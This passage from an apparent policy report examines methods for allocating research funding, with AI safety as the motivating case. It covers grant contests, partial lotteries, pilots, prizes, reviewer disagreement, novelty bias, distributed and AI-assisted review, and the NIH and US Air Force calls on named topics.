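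In the contest model, applicants' effort depends on the value of the prize and the number of winners, so shortening the form would not reduce it. Gross and Bergstrom report two cases consistent with this. When the Australian scheme halved the length of its application, researchers spent more time on it. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced a short first round in 2012, found that it hardly reduced the total workload, and later dropped it. Applicants did spend less time on the shorter form used by a small Australian fund for health services research. They spent about 7 days each, according to *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*, while lead researchers in the national scheme spent 21 to 27. But the fund's typical grant was about AU$70,000, while the national scheme's average was nearer AU$630,000, so the smaller sum may explain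 the difference as well as the shorter form does.

Under partial randomisation, passing the quality check wins only a chance of funding, so applicants have less reason to polish their proposals. In the model, a lottery for which 45 per cent of applicants qualify is as efficient as a competition that funds 45 per cent, however few the lottery funds. If five days' work were enough to enter the draw, the 500 applicants would together spend about 11 working years on their proposals and save 23. Some of the money would go to good projects when it could have gone to the best ones, but this loss is small if reviewers cannot identify the best ones anyway. Gross and Bergstrom knew of no study that had compared the two systems in practice, although a few funders, including the Volkswagen Foundation, had begun to use lotteries.

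### Review before the work and after it

Competition affects which ideas researchers propose as well as how long they spend writing. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, Gross and Bergstrom (2021) compare review before the work is done, as for a grant, with review afterward, as for a journal. They assume that scientists value an experiment by how much it changes people's beliefs.

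Their example is an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. In the field, 70 per cent of scientists are nearly certain that there is none, and the other 30 per cent are nearly certain that there is. Those who are wrong learn something worth 1 from the result, and the others learn nothing. A scientist who believes there is life expects her result to surprise 70 per cent of her colleagues, so she values publishing it at 0.7. To get a grant, however, she must persuade reviewers who all expect the experiment to prove them right. If they consider only what they would learn themselves, they value the proposal at zero. If they consider what the whole field would learn, 70 per cent of them value it at 0.3 and 30 per cent at 0.7, for an average of 0.42.

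A scientist's disagreement with her field can therefore help her once she has a result, but not when she applies for a grant. Since most scientists need grants, they propose work their reviewers already find plausible. Even after the work is done, reviewers will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke if they are sure enough of the opposite. The model also compares only questions of equal importance, while a possible treatment for a deadly disease may be worth testing even if it is unlikely to work. Caution in proposals is not necessarily bad, because unpopular ideas are often wrong. Gross and Bergstrom say they cannot yet judge whether it helps or harms science.

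Some evidence suggests that the caution is real. Gross and Bergstrom cite a survey of scientists who had received fast grants for Covid-19 research. Asked what they would do with steady, unrestricted funding at their current level, 78 per cent said they would change their research a lot, and 44 per cent said they would pursue hypotheses that others consider unlikely. The question was hypothetical, however, and the scientists were not committing to anything by answering it. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) describes a study that found European Research Council panels were biased against applicants with a history of high-risk work. The bias arose mainly in the first stage, when panel members had only a brief description and a CV. A short first round may save applicants time, but it may also be where funders screen out unusual proposals.

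Funders can reduce the problem cheaply by telling reviewers to judge a proposal by what the field would learn from it, and by having reviewers meet to find out where they disagree. This should matter more in AI safety than in most subjects, because the specialists are so divided. If each reviewer consulted only their own beliefs, the panel would turn down the experiments most likely to settle the disagreement.

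### Twenty long shots or fifty pilots

Suppose a funder does receive risky proposals and has £10 million, enough for 20 projects at £0.5 million each. A safe project has a 60 per cent chance of producing something worth 1 unit, and a long shot has a 2 per cent chance of producing something worth 50 units. Twenty safe projects are worth 12 units on average and are almost certain to produce something. Twenty long shots are worth 20 units on average, but there is a 67 per cent chance (0.98^20) that they all fail and the official who chose them has nothing to show for the £10 million.

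The funder can do better by first paying for 50 pilots at £0.1 million each, which costs £5 million. On average, one of the 50 is a future success. Suppose the pilot results allow the funder to keep every future success and drop 80 per cent of the others. About 11 projects then receive a further £0.4 million each, which brings the total cost to about £9.3 million. The expected value is 50, and the chance of ending with nothing falls to 36 per cent.

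Almost all of this gain depends on the pilots showing which projects will succeed. If the funder keeps only half of the projects that would succeed, while still dropping 80 per cent of those that would fail, the expected value is 25, only a little better than funding 20 long shots outright. If the pilots are uninformative, the funder in effect keeps one project in five at random. The expected value is then 10, less than the safe projects would have brought, because half the budget went on pilots.

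| Plan | Average cost | Expected value | Chance that nothing succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 safe projects | £10m | 12 | Almost nil |
| 20 long shots | £10m | 20 | 67% |
| 50 pilots that keep every future success | £9.3m | 50 | 36% |
| 50 pilots that keep half of the future successes | £9.1m | 25 | 61% |
| 50 pilots that reveal nothing | £9.0m | 10 | 82% |

The funder must also be willing to drop projects. If it kept every project that would succeed but dropped only half of those that would fail, £10 million would pay for just 32 pilots and the continuation of the projects it kept, with an expected value of 32.

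These figures are optimistic because they rest on two assumptions. The first is that the projects succeed or fail independently. If all 20 long shots relied on the same doubtful idea, for example that researchers can read an AI system's intentions from its inner workings, the chance of getting nothing would rise from 67 per cent towards 98 per cent. A funder of long shots therefore needs many projects based on different ideas. The second assumption is that researchers propose the same projects whatever happens after the pilot. Manso's model suggests that researchers who know four in five pilots will lose their funding have good reason to propose work that looks promising within months. The funder could weaken this incentive by letting researchers whose pilots failed apply for another without counting the failure against them.

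Pilots work well for some safety research. For example, a few months are enough to find out whether a new kind of monitor catches any planted sabotage. Pilots work much less well in the areas that O'Brien's specialists called important but intractable, because a promising start on a problem like eliciting latent knowledge may look the same as a hopeless one. In those areas, the funder has to choose between paying in full for a few projects that are unlikely to succeed and funding none.

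### Paying only for results

Prizes for a stated result avoid several of these difficulties. Kalil (2006), in *Prizes for Technological Innovation*, calls them inducement prizes, to distinguish them from recognition prizes such as the Nobel, which honour past work. The state pays only if someone achieves the result. Nobody reviews proposals, so contestants put their effort into the research itself, and a scientist whom every panel would have turned down can still enter and win.

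With a prize, the contestants bear the loss instead of the state. Suppose the state wants 20 teams to attempt the long shots described above, each spending £0.5 million of its own money for a 2 per cent chance of success. There is a 33 per cent chance that at least one team succeeds, so the prize has to be about £30 million for the average team to break even. On average the state pays £10 million, the same as the grants would have cost. Few university laboratories have £0.5 million to risk on a 1-in-50 chance, and teams that dislike the risk will want a bigger prize. A prize therefore attracts companies and well-funded teams, some of which will duplicate one another's work, while grants reach people who have ideas but no capital.

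A prize also needs a goal that the state can write down in advance and a test that shows who has reached it. Without them, a team cannot estimate its chance of being paid, and the judges may have to reward something useless that technically meets the rules. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, concludes that prizes are effective when the goal is clear but nobody knows how to reach it. Some safety problems meet this condition. A state could offer a prize for a proof, checkable by computer, of a stated theorem, or for a monitor that catches a set share of sabotage attempts planted by the judges. The judges would have to keep these attempts secret and invent new ones for the final test, because otherwise contestants would build a monitor that catches the known attempts and little else.

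An invention can pass a prize's test without being useful. Kremer and Williams (2010) observe in *Incentivizing Innovation* that prizes have spurred research but have typically rewarded demonstration projects rather than products that people could use on a large scale. They suggest making the reward depend on a market test as well. An advance market commitment, their term for a purchase commitment, does this because the inventor earns money only if users want the product. Their example is a $1.5 billion pilot for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a cause of pneumonia. Companies had already done most of the work of developing that vaccine, so the pilot was a better test of whether a promise to buy increases supply than of whether it produces an invention.

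A government could make a similar promise to buy monitoring software for its departments if the software met a standard and the departments chose to use it. That would reward software that works not only in a contest but also in an ordinary office, where false alarms waste people's time.

Kremer and Williams want such schemes to supplement existing incentives, not replace them, and safety research gives another reason not to rely on them alone. No test can yet show whether an advanced AI system is safe, so working out what a test should measure is part of the research, and a state has to pay for that work before anyone can say what would count as success.

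## Experiments on choosing among proposals

Funders usually receive more proposals than they can pay for and have to choose among them. This choice is easier to test than most parts of science funding, because a second panel can review the same proposals at a small cost relative to the grants. Most of the experiments come from medicine, but two large ones were in machine learning, where many AI safety researchers publish.

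### How often reviewers agree

For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, by having 43 reviewers score and criticise 25 real cancer applications in the usual format. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer together than two scores for different applications. The reviewers also disagreed about how bad a score a given number of weaknesses deserved. These results are less bad than they sound because the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so the sample contained no poor proposals that everyone might have marked down.

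Studies with a wider range of proposals find more agreement. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if reviewers always give a proposal the same score and 0 if they agree no better than the NIH reviewers did. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 in nine programmes of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. An exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which found very high agreement in a large European Union scheme and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. But reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high score will have similar scores even if they haven't distinguished the better proposals from the worse ones.

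A funder can reduce the effect of disagreement by asking more people. If the intraclass correlation for single reviewers is r, the average scores of two separate panels of k reviewers should correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If two reviewers' scores for the same proposals correlate at 0.3, the average scores of two separate three-person panels would correlate at 0.56. Reaching 0.8 would take ten reviewers per panel, and few safety funders could find ten qualified people for every proposal.

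NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested how often committees disagree in real decisions. In 2014 its organisers sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about 43 of them, or 26 per cent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat in 2021 with 882 papers, in which the committees did not know about the experiment. They disagreed about 203 papers, or 23 per cent. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed about 35 per cent. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 51 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent by chance. The committees' average scores correlated at 0.59, about what the formula gives for panels of three with r slightly above 0.3. The correlation was already 0.58 before authors replied and reviewers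 discussed the papers, so these steps hardly improved agreement.

The committees disagreed most about the best papers. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. They also rarely agreed on which papers raised ethical problems. One flagged 23 for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, and again only three were on both lists. Noticing capability spillover takes a similar kind of judgement, so a safety funder that relies on two or three reviewers to do it should expect them to miss a lot.

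Reviewers agree more often on which proposals to reject than on which to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved money for 81 to 82 per cent of the weaker applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the strongest. Some of that gap is due to chance, because two reviewers who each reject most proposals will often reject the same ones. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. They tested factors including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, and found mostly small effects. Matching reviewers to proposals more carefully is therefore unlikely to remove much of the disagreement.

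*Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* (Krummel, 2026) asked reviewers of biomedical manuscripts to score quality and impact separately. Across 162 reviews, the quality scores were more consistent than the impact scores. A safety funder could likewise ask reviewers whether an experiment would work and decide for itself how much the result would matter.

A funder can also estimate how often two panels would disagree without paying for a second one. *The Review Lottery* (2026) used review scores from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, to simulate the decisions of two committees. With three reviewers per paper, the simulation reproduced the disagreement that NeurIPS had measured in 2021. Any funder that keeps each reviewer's scores could try the same calculation. Grant panels may disagree more than the conference figures suggest, though, because a proposal,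 unlike a paper, contains a plan but no results.

### Whether reviewers mark down new ideas

Disagreement among reviewers makes a funder's choices erratic, but it doesn't necessarily favour one kind of proposal. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested for a bias against new ideas by running a real grant competition at a medical school, described in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They removed the applicants' names from 150 proposals and randomly assigned 15 to each of 142 researchers, producing 2,130 evaluations. They counted a proposal as novel if its keywords formed combinations that earlier papers had not used. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, an earlier working paper on the same competition, reports that each additional standard deviation of novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5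 percentile points.

A proposal two standard deviations more novel than average would thus fall from the 90th percentile to the 81st, and a funder that supports one proposal in ten would reject it. The penalty is small compared with the disagreement between reviewers, but adding reviewers does not reduce it, because averaging their scores evens out individual differences but leaves their shared preference for familiar ideas.

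The experiment does not show that the preference is a mistake, because nobody knows which of the 150 proposals would have succeeded. Unusual ideas may fail more often, but doubts about feasibility explained less than half of the penalty. The evaluators were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. In a small field, an approach could therefore score lower simply because several panel members know it well.

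Journals seem to treat novelty differently. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, measuring novelty by unusual combinations of sources in the reference lists. The acceptance rate was 6.5 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of manuscripts than for the least novel fifth. Together, the two studies fit Gross and Bergstrom's prediction that a surprising idea fares better once its author has a result, though they measure novelty differently and only one assigned reviewers at random.

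Discussion can make reviewers more cautious. For *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues recruited 369 evaluators for two university grant competitions with 97 projects in total. After each evaluator scored a project, the experimenters showed them other scores, randomly set higher or lower than their own, and let them revise their score. Evaluators who saw lower scores reduced their own by more points than those who saw higher scores raised theirs. Their written reasons suggest this was because they looked for weaknesses after seeing lower scores but didn't look for strengths after seeing higher ones.

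A meeting can therefore cause a panel to reject a proposal that one reviewer loves and another dislikes. A meeting may still be worth holding to find out where the reviewers disagree, but the funder should record their scores beforehand and consider them when it decides. Another remedy is to let one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the rest. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) announced that NSF would try "Golden Tickets", which let a single reviewer champion a proposal that the panel might reject.

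The little evidence on divisive proposals is not encouraging. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* followed 227 successful medical applications and found that those with better average scores had more citations, while disagreement among reviewers made no difference. But the scheme funded only 11 per cent of applications, chosen by average score, so most of those that badly split a panel were rejected and left out of the study. Those are the proposals a golden ticket would fund. A safety funder could test a few of them cheaply with grants as small as those of AISI's Challenge Fund.

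### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers can disagree considerably and still be right on average. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) compared the review scores of more than 130,000 project grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 with what the grants produced. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7 per cent fewer publications, 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer follow-on patents. These differences remained after Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's record and institution, so the reviewers had apparently noticed something that was not in the applicant's CV.

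Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) used the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20 per cent of applications, because funders now rarely support applications with worse scores. Within that group, the scores barely predicted which grants would be productive.

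Both results can be correct. In an invented example, scores and later results have a correlation of 0.4 across all applicants, and both follow a bell curve. If a funder picks two applications at random, the one with the better score will produce the better result 63 per cent of the time. Among the top fifth of applications by score, the scores are less than half as spread out, but luck and other factors the reviewers could not foresee vary as much as before. The correlation therefore falls to 0.2, and the better-scored application produces the better result only 56 per cent of the time. The reviewers are equally skilled in both cases, but their task is harder in the second because the easy comparisons have been removed.

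The two papers also asked different questions. Li and Agha measured the average relationship between scores and outcomes, which 130,000 grants can reveal even if it is weak, while Fang and his colleagues asked whether scores can sort individual grants. Li and Agha's sample, though larger, also leaves out every application that the NIH turned down. It therefore probably understates how well reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones, especially if officials fund badly scored applications because they know of some merit that the scores missed.

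Rejected work is rarely traced, but Cortes and Lawrence (2021) did this for machine learning in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They followed 680 papers rejected from the 2014 NeurIPS conference, which they had organised. Rejected papers with higher review scores tended to receive more citations later, but scores and citations were not correlated among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones, and attributed half of the variation in scores to the reviewers' subjective preferences.

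Citations are a crude measure of success, especially in safety research, where a widely cited method may not protect anyone. But if reviewers cannot predict even citations among good papers, a funder has little reason to trust small differences in their scores. NIH has itself proposed using broader ratings. In August 2026, its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) criticised funding cut-offs for overemphasising numerical scores. NIH's *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026) describes the proposed replacement, in which the review panel would put each application into one of three broad categories.

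A funder must still choose among proposals in the same category, either by having officials decide or by drawing lots. At the NIH, officials decide, weighing the agency's priorities as well as the reviews. This lets them use more of their knowledge, but it also leaves more room for political pressure.

### What the lotteries have shown

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses the most careful version of partial randomisation. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2022) describes a statistical model that estimates each proposal's rank and the uncertainty around it, correcting for strict and lenient reviewers. The foundation funds a proposal if its whole range of likely ranks is above the funding line and rejects it if the whole range is below. It can then draw lots among the proposals whose ranges cross the line, since the reviews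 don't settle those cases.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. A panel first checks that each proposal is suitable, without knowing who wrote it. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 325 applicants, of whom 126 replied. Of those who replied, 63 per cent accepted the lottery for these grants and 25 per cent opposed it, while 40 per cent supported a lottery for other types of grant. Past winners liked the lottery more than losers did.

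Most respondents also said that the lottery had not changed how long they spent on the application. This is weak evidence against the contest model's prediction that a draw would save researchers' time. Respondents may misremember their hours, and applicants who don't know exactly where the quality threshold lies still have a reason to polish their proposals.

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder independent of the carmaker, added a lottery to its *Experiment!* scheme in 2017. A jury chose some projects, and the foundation drew others at random from the same shortlist. In 2022 the British Academy began to draw lots for its small grants in the humanities and social sciences, worth up to £10,000. It reported a wider mix of ethnicities and institutions among applicants and winners. A fairer or broader intake may be a good reason to use a lottery, but it does not show whether the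 research improved.

Measuring the effect of grants by comparing the winners and losers of a lottery would take many applicants. If 20 per cent of applicants would produce an important result without a grant and 30 per cent with one, a study would need about 290 winners and 290 losers to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Comparing a lottery with a panel would take even more grants, because both groups get money and the difference between them would probably be smaller. If 30 per cent of the panel's choices succeeded and 27 per cent of the lottery's, the study would need about 3,500 grants of each kind. AISI's alignment fund, with some 60 projects in its first round, is far too small for either study. A safety funder could adopt a lottery because it is cheap and hard to manipulate, but could not expect to learn from its own results within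 a few years whether the lottery picked better research.

### Review by applicants and by machines

A lottery still needs reviewers for the quality check, and Stafford, Butters and colleagues report in *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* that funders find it increasingly difficult to recruit them. The foundation therefore tried distributed peer review, in which the applicants to a call review one another's proposals. The number of reviewers then grows with the number of proposals, so each reviewer's workload stays the same. If 150 proposals need three reviews each, 30 independent experts would each have to write 15, while the applicants would each write three.

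The foundation also sent the same proposals to a traditional panel. According to Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (2025), the two methods' choices overlapped somewhat. This is unsurprising given the NeurIPS results, since two ordinary panels would not have chosen the same list either. Without a second panel of each kind, a funder cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from chance.

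In Britain, the main attraction of distributed review has been speed. The government's Metascience Unit, set up in 2024 to run experiments on research funding, tried it and found that it shortened assessment. IFP's *Science Agencies Need Metascience Units* says one of the unit's pilots cut three months from grant decisions. Research on Research Institute's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience* reports that the government will now extend distributed review to every research council in UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. Saving three months matters in a field that moves as fast as AI, but it doesn't show that the funding decisions are better.

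Applicants who review each other's proposals have a reason to mark down their rivals. In a laboratory experiment by Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), *Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game*, people made images and judged one another's work. When they competed for rewards, they reviewed less fairly and agreed with one another less. A funder can remove much of the motive by dividing applicants into two groups with separate budgets and having each group judge the other's proposals. This works less well in a small field, because people in different groups may be close collaborators or old enemies.

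UKRI is also leading a test of whether reviewers need to see every proposal. Stafford (2026) describes a "shadow experiment" in which funders' staff predict which proposals are least likely to succeed. The predictions do not affect funding decisions. The participating schemes finish by the end of 2026. If staff can identify the weakest third, for example, scarce reviewers could spend their time on the rest.

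Software may soon do more of the reviewing. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* (2026) reports a test by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard, who run a service that pays academics to review draft papers. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a competing review for each of 134 reviews from the service. Three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87 per cent of the time. An OpenAI model that also judged the pairs chose the AI review every time.

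King and Worthington had expected to find a case for human reviewers, which makes their result more credible. But their paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and it concerns reviews of finished papers, not proposals. It also measures a review's quality by how good it looks to an editor, not by whether its verdict proves correct. King worries about letting OpenAI and Anthropic decide what counts as good science, and he and Worthington warn that AI reviews could push research towards conventional ideas. Both worries are more serious in AI safety. A model that penalized novelty as human reviewers do would apply that penalty to every proposal, and a state that used a company's model to rank research into that company's products would introduce a conflict of interest.

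### The NSF's planned comparisons

Trials large enough to measure results would need a funder the size of NSF. In August 2026 NSF opened 12 calls worth over $1.5 billion and said many of them would enable "structured experiments" on proposal design, award length, review methods and funding speed. It encourages applicants to ask for up to five years of support for ambitious work and to use short, fast grants to test new ideas. In September Stone added distributed review and new measures of novelty to the list of things to try.

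These experiments do not yet appear in the rules of funding calls, at least in chemistry. NSF's *MPS Chemistry Research Programs (MPS Chem)* (2026) offers $150 million for about 300 awards. It allows panel review, review by individual outside experts and internal review, and expressly excludes any other method. That rules out distributed review, though panels may still be able to use golden tickets.

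Award length poses a different problem because applicants choose how many years to request. Researchers who ask for five years probably differ from those who ask for three in ambition, seniority or the kind of chemistry they do. If the five-year awards produce better work, nobody will know whether the extra time was the reason. NSF could solve this by selecting the winners first and then drawing lots to decide which of them get the longer award. At the chemistry programme's average of $500,000, the 12 calls would fund about 3,000 awards, enough to detect a fairly large effect, though the results would take more than five years to arrive.

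NSF would also have to compare awards made at the same time, because its procedures keep changing. It revised its review rules in December 2025 while clearing a backlog from a 43-day government shutdown. The money for the calls is not certain either. An NSF spokesperson told FedScoop that it depends on the annual budget process (*NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*).

A new Office of Metascience will run the comparisons. NSF's *Office of Metascience* promises that the office will publish its experiments and findings, but as of 8 October 2026 NSF had not yet advertised for someone to run it (NSF, 2026). Some researchers distrust the plan. Mary Feeney, a former NSF programme director, told AIP that such an office should be independent and not serve a political agenda (*Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan*, 2026). A more basic problem is that there is no accepted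 measure of scientific quality. Faherty (2026), in *New Science’s Report on the NSF*, gives this as one reason most proposed reforms cannot currently be judged.

| Study or trial | What it compares | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Agha; Fang, Bowen and Casadevall | NIH grants with better and worse scores | Research outcomes: publications and citations |
| Cortes and Lawrence | Accepted and rejected NeurIPS papers | Research outcomes: citations |
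| Boudreau and colleagues; Lane and colleagues | Reviewers' scores under random assignment | Scores only |
| Swiss lottery | Proposals near the funding line | How the method sorts proposals |
| New Zealand lottery | Supporters and opponents among applicants | Opinions and reported effort |
| Volkswagen lottery | Projects from a jury and from a draw | Who won and how applicants viewed it |
| British Academy lottery | Rounds before and after the change | Who applied and who won |
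| Volkswagen distributed review | Applicants and a panel judging the same proposals | Overlap between the choices |
| UK Metascience Unit's pilots | New and standard procedures | Time taken to decide |
| NSF's calls of 2026 | Review methods and award lengths, as planned | No results yet |

### Choosing when the experts have a stake

The findings about noise should apply well to AI safety, since two of the best experiments used machine-learning papers and the specialists in O'Brien's survey were few and divided. There is less evidence on conflicts of interest. A funder that excludes applicants, their collaborators and everyone who works for an AI company may have hardly anyone left who understands the newest models.

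Strict exclusion can also make decisions worse. Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. On balance, their knowledge improved decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. Boudreau's reviewers were harsher on work close to their own, but they did not know whose proposals they were reading. Hiding applicants' names may therefore remove some of the favouritism while keeping the benefit of reviewers' knowledge, although reviewers in a field this small can often guess who wrote a proposal.

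Employees of AI companies have a stake that the NIH reviewers mostly lacked, because a successful project might delay their employer's product. They may also know from unpublished work that a proposed method fails. A funder could test how much this conflict of interest affects reviews by sending the same proposals to randomly chosen company and independent reviewers, and checking whether the gap between the two groups' scores is wider for research that could embarrass a company. Until somebody does this, a funder would do well to take company reviewers' advice only on methods.

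Based on the evidence, a safety funder has little reason to spend weeks ranking the proposals that pass, and can reasonably choose among them by lottery. The funder should first group the proposals by approach and draw from each group, or it may fund five versions of one idea. Distributed review is riskier. It suits mathematics and theory, where applicants are the obvious experts, but a proposal to test whether a model helps with biological weapons may contain details that should not be shared with every rival applicant.

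## Natural experiments on funders that name the topic

A panel can choose only among the proposals it receives, so a state that wants work on a neglected problem first has to get researchers to propose it. The NIH and the US Air Force have run competitions on set topics alongside open ones, and economists have used the records to measure the effects of naming a topic.

### The price of a change of direction

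Researchers choose the topics of most NIH research grants, but the agency also issues calls on set topics such as childhood brain tumours, typically reserving $2–3 million for each. Myers (2020, *The Elasticity of Science*) used these calls to estimate how much funding it takes to change what scientists work on. Some topics come from members of Congress, who ask for research on particular diseases. NIH staff told Myers that they choose others to fill gaps in what the agency funds.

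Myers needed to know how far each call was from what each scientist already did. He used the algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, a database of medical papers. It breaks each text into topics and scores the similarity of two texts, a and b, by adding up, over all topics,

λ(a) × λ(b) / f,

where λ rises with the number of times a text mentions the topic and f is the topic's frequency in the whole literature. A shared topic that occurs in one text in 10,000 therefore counts for 100 times as much as one that occurs in one text in 100. Two papers that both mention mice may have little in common, while two that both mention the Zika virus probably do.

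He then compared the calls with the earlier publications of about 140,000 scientists who might have applied, which gave him more than 20 million scientist–call pairs. The scientist applied in about one pair in 1,800. A larger fund attracts more applicants, but the added competition deters others, so Myers estimated the competition each scientist would have expected and held it constant. Similarity to past work mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. In one version of the estimates, a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's past work drew 17.5 more applications per 10,000 scientists, while a fund one standard deviation larger drew 4.1 more. A fund would therefore have to be more than four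 standard deviations larger to offset one standard deviation of distance from past work.

Myers, in the appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, illustrates the result with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Her typical next project would be a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. A project one standard deviation closer to her last one would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. His estimates imply that she would find the two equally attractive if the HIV-like virus brought four times the expected funding. If the dengue trial offered a 20 per cent chance of $1 million, for example, the other project would have to offer the same chance of $4 million. That is a large difference for two projects that both test a vaccine against a virus in the same animal. The abstract of a draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost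 of a move of this size at an extra $1 million a year. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a 30 per cent change in a scientist's work, which is common in the data, would take roughly $4 million, more than any of the NIH's usual grants.

Those prices are for moving an average scientist, which a funder rarely has to do. A typical application to one of the NIH's calls was one of about 25, out of 140,000 possible applicants, and most applicants already worked on related topics. Naming a topic mainly recruits such scientists, so a funder can fill a call without paying much extra if they exist. First-year awards under the NIH's calls were about 9 per cent larger than open grants in the same area and year, or 22 per cent larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist.

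Myers used a quirk in the NIH's organisation to test whether the grants changed what the winners did. Review groups organised by scientific subject score the proposals, but the money comes from institutes that mostly specialise in a disease. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances of funding because one institute has more money that year. Winners published more than comparable losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Myers reports that both effects faded after four to five years. A state that wants a lasting body of researchers on a topic would have to keep funding it or make the topic a good career some other way.

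Despite the switching costs, Myers does not conclude that calls on set topics waste money. The scientists who pursued them appeared to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost. But he measured productivity by publications, so we can't tell from his results whether the NIH chose the right topics. If staff aim their calls at areas that scientists have avoided, the estimated price may also include compensation for working on a topic that looks unpromising, not only for its distance from a scientist's earlier work. Scientists would have the same reason to avoid a call on the safety problems that O'Brien's specialists considered important but intractable.

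The dollar amounts probably do not carry over to AI safety. A single piece of biomedical equipment can cost more than $100,000, while a theorist who changes subject mostly needs time to read. But ordinary grants do not pay for that time, since funders expect results from the start. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus.

### How narrowly to name the technology

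The NIH's calls named a subject, whereas the Air Force often named the exact product it wanted. For example, the Air Force used its programme of research awards for small firms to seek an affordable, durable coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of competition using 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme before.

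In both kinds of competition, three officials scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force funded proposals from the top down until the money for that competition ran out. The last winner and the first loser were therefore nearly alike. Firms with better scores might have done better anyway, so Howell and colleagues let outcomes vary with score on each side of the cutoff and measured the jump at the cutoff. In an invented example, the share of firms that later win a military contract rises from 10 per cent among the weakest losers to 14 per cent just below the cutoff, and is 26 per cent just above it. The estimated effect of the award is then about 12 percentage points. The method would fail if officials adjusted scores to get their favourites funded, but no single official could easily do so, and firms did not bunch just above the cutoff.

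| Outcome over the next three years or more | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning an award for a named technology |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | Up 11.4 percentage points | No clear effect |
| Venture capital investment | Up 12 points | None |
| At least one patent | Up 8.9 points | No gain, possibly a fall |
| At least one highly original patent | Up 7 points | None |
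| Repeat awards from the programme | None | Probably a large rise |

An open award was worth about $50,000 for three months' work, and an award for a named technology about $150,000 for nine months. An effect of 11.4 percentage points means that roughly nine open awards, costing $440,000 in total, produced one additional firm with a military contract. That cost excludes the larger second-stage awards that some firms later won. The estimate is imprecise, but the difference between the two kinds of award was unlikely to be due to chance. Awards for named technologies had brought no such benefits between 2003 and 2016, so the difference did not arise just because open competitions took the good projects away from them.

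Contracts and investment are only indirect measures of better technology. A replacement for silver paint could be useful to the Air Force without interesting any investor. Howell and colleagues answer that the military can use a technology from the programme only by signing a further contract, so a named product that leads to no further contract has not reached an aircraft. But the study follows firms, not technologies, so a firm's later contract may be for a different invention.

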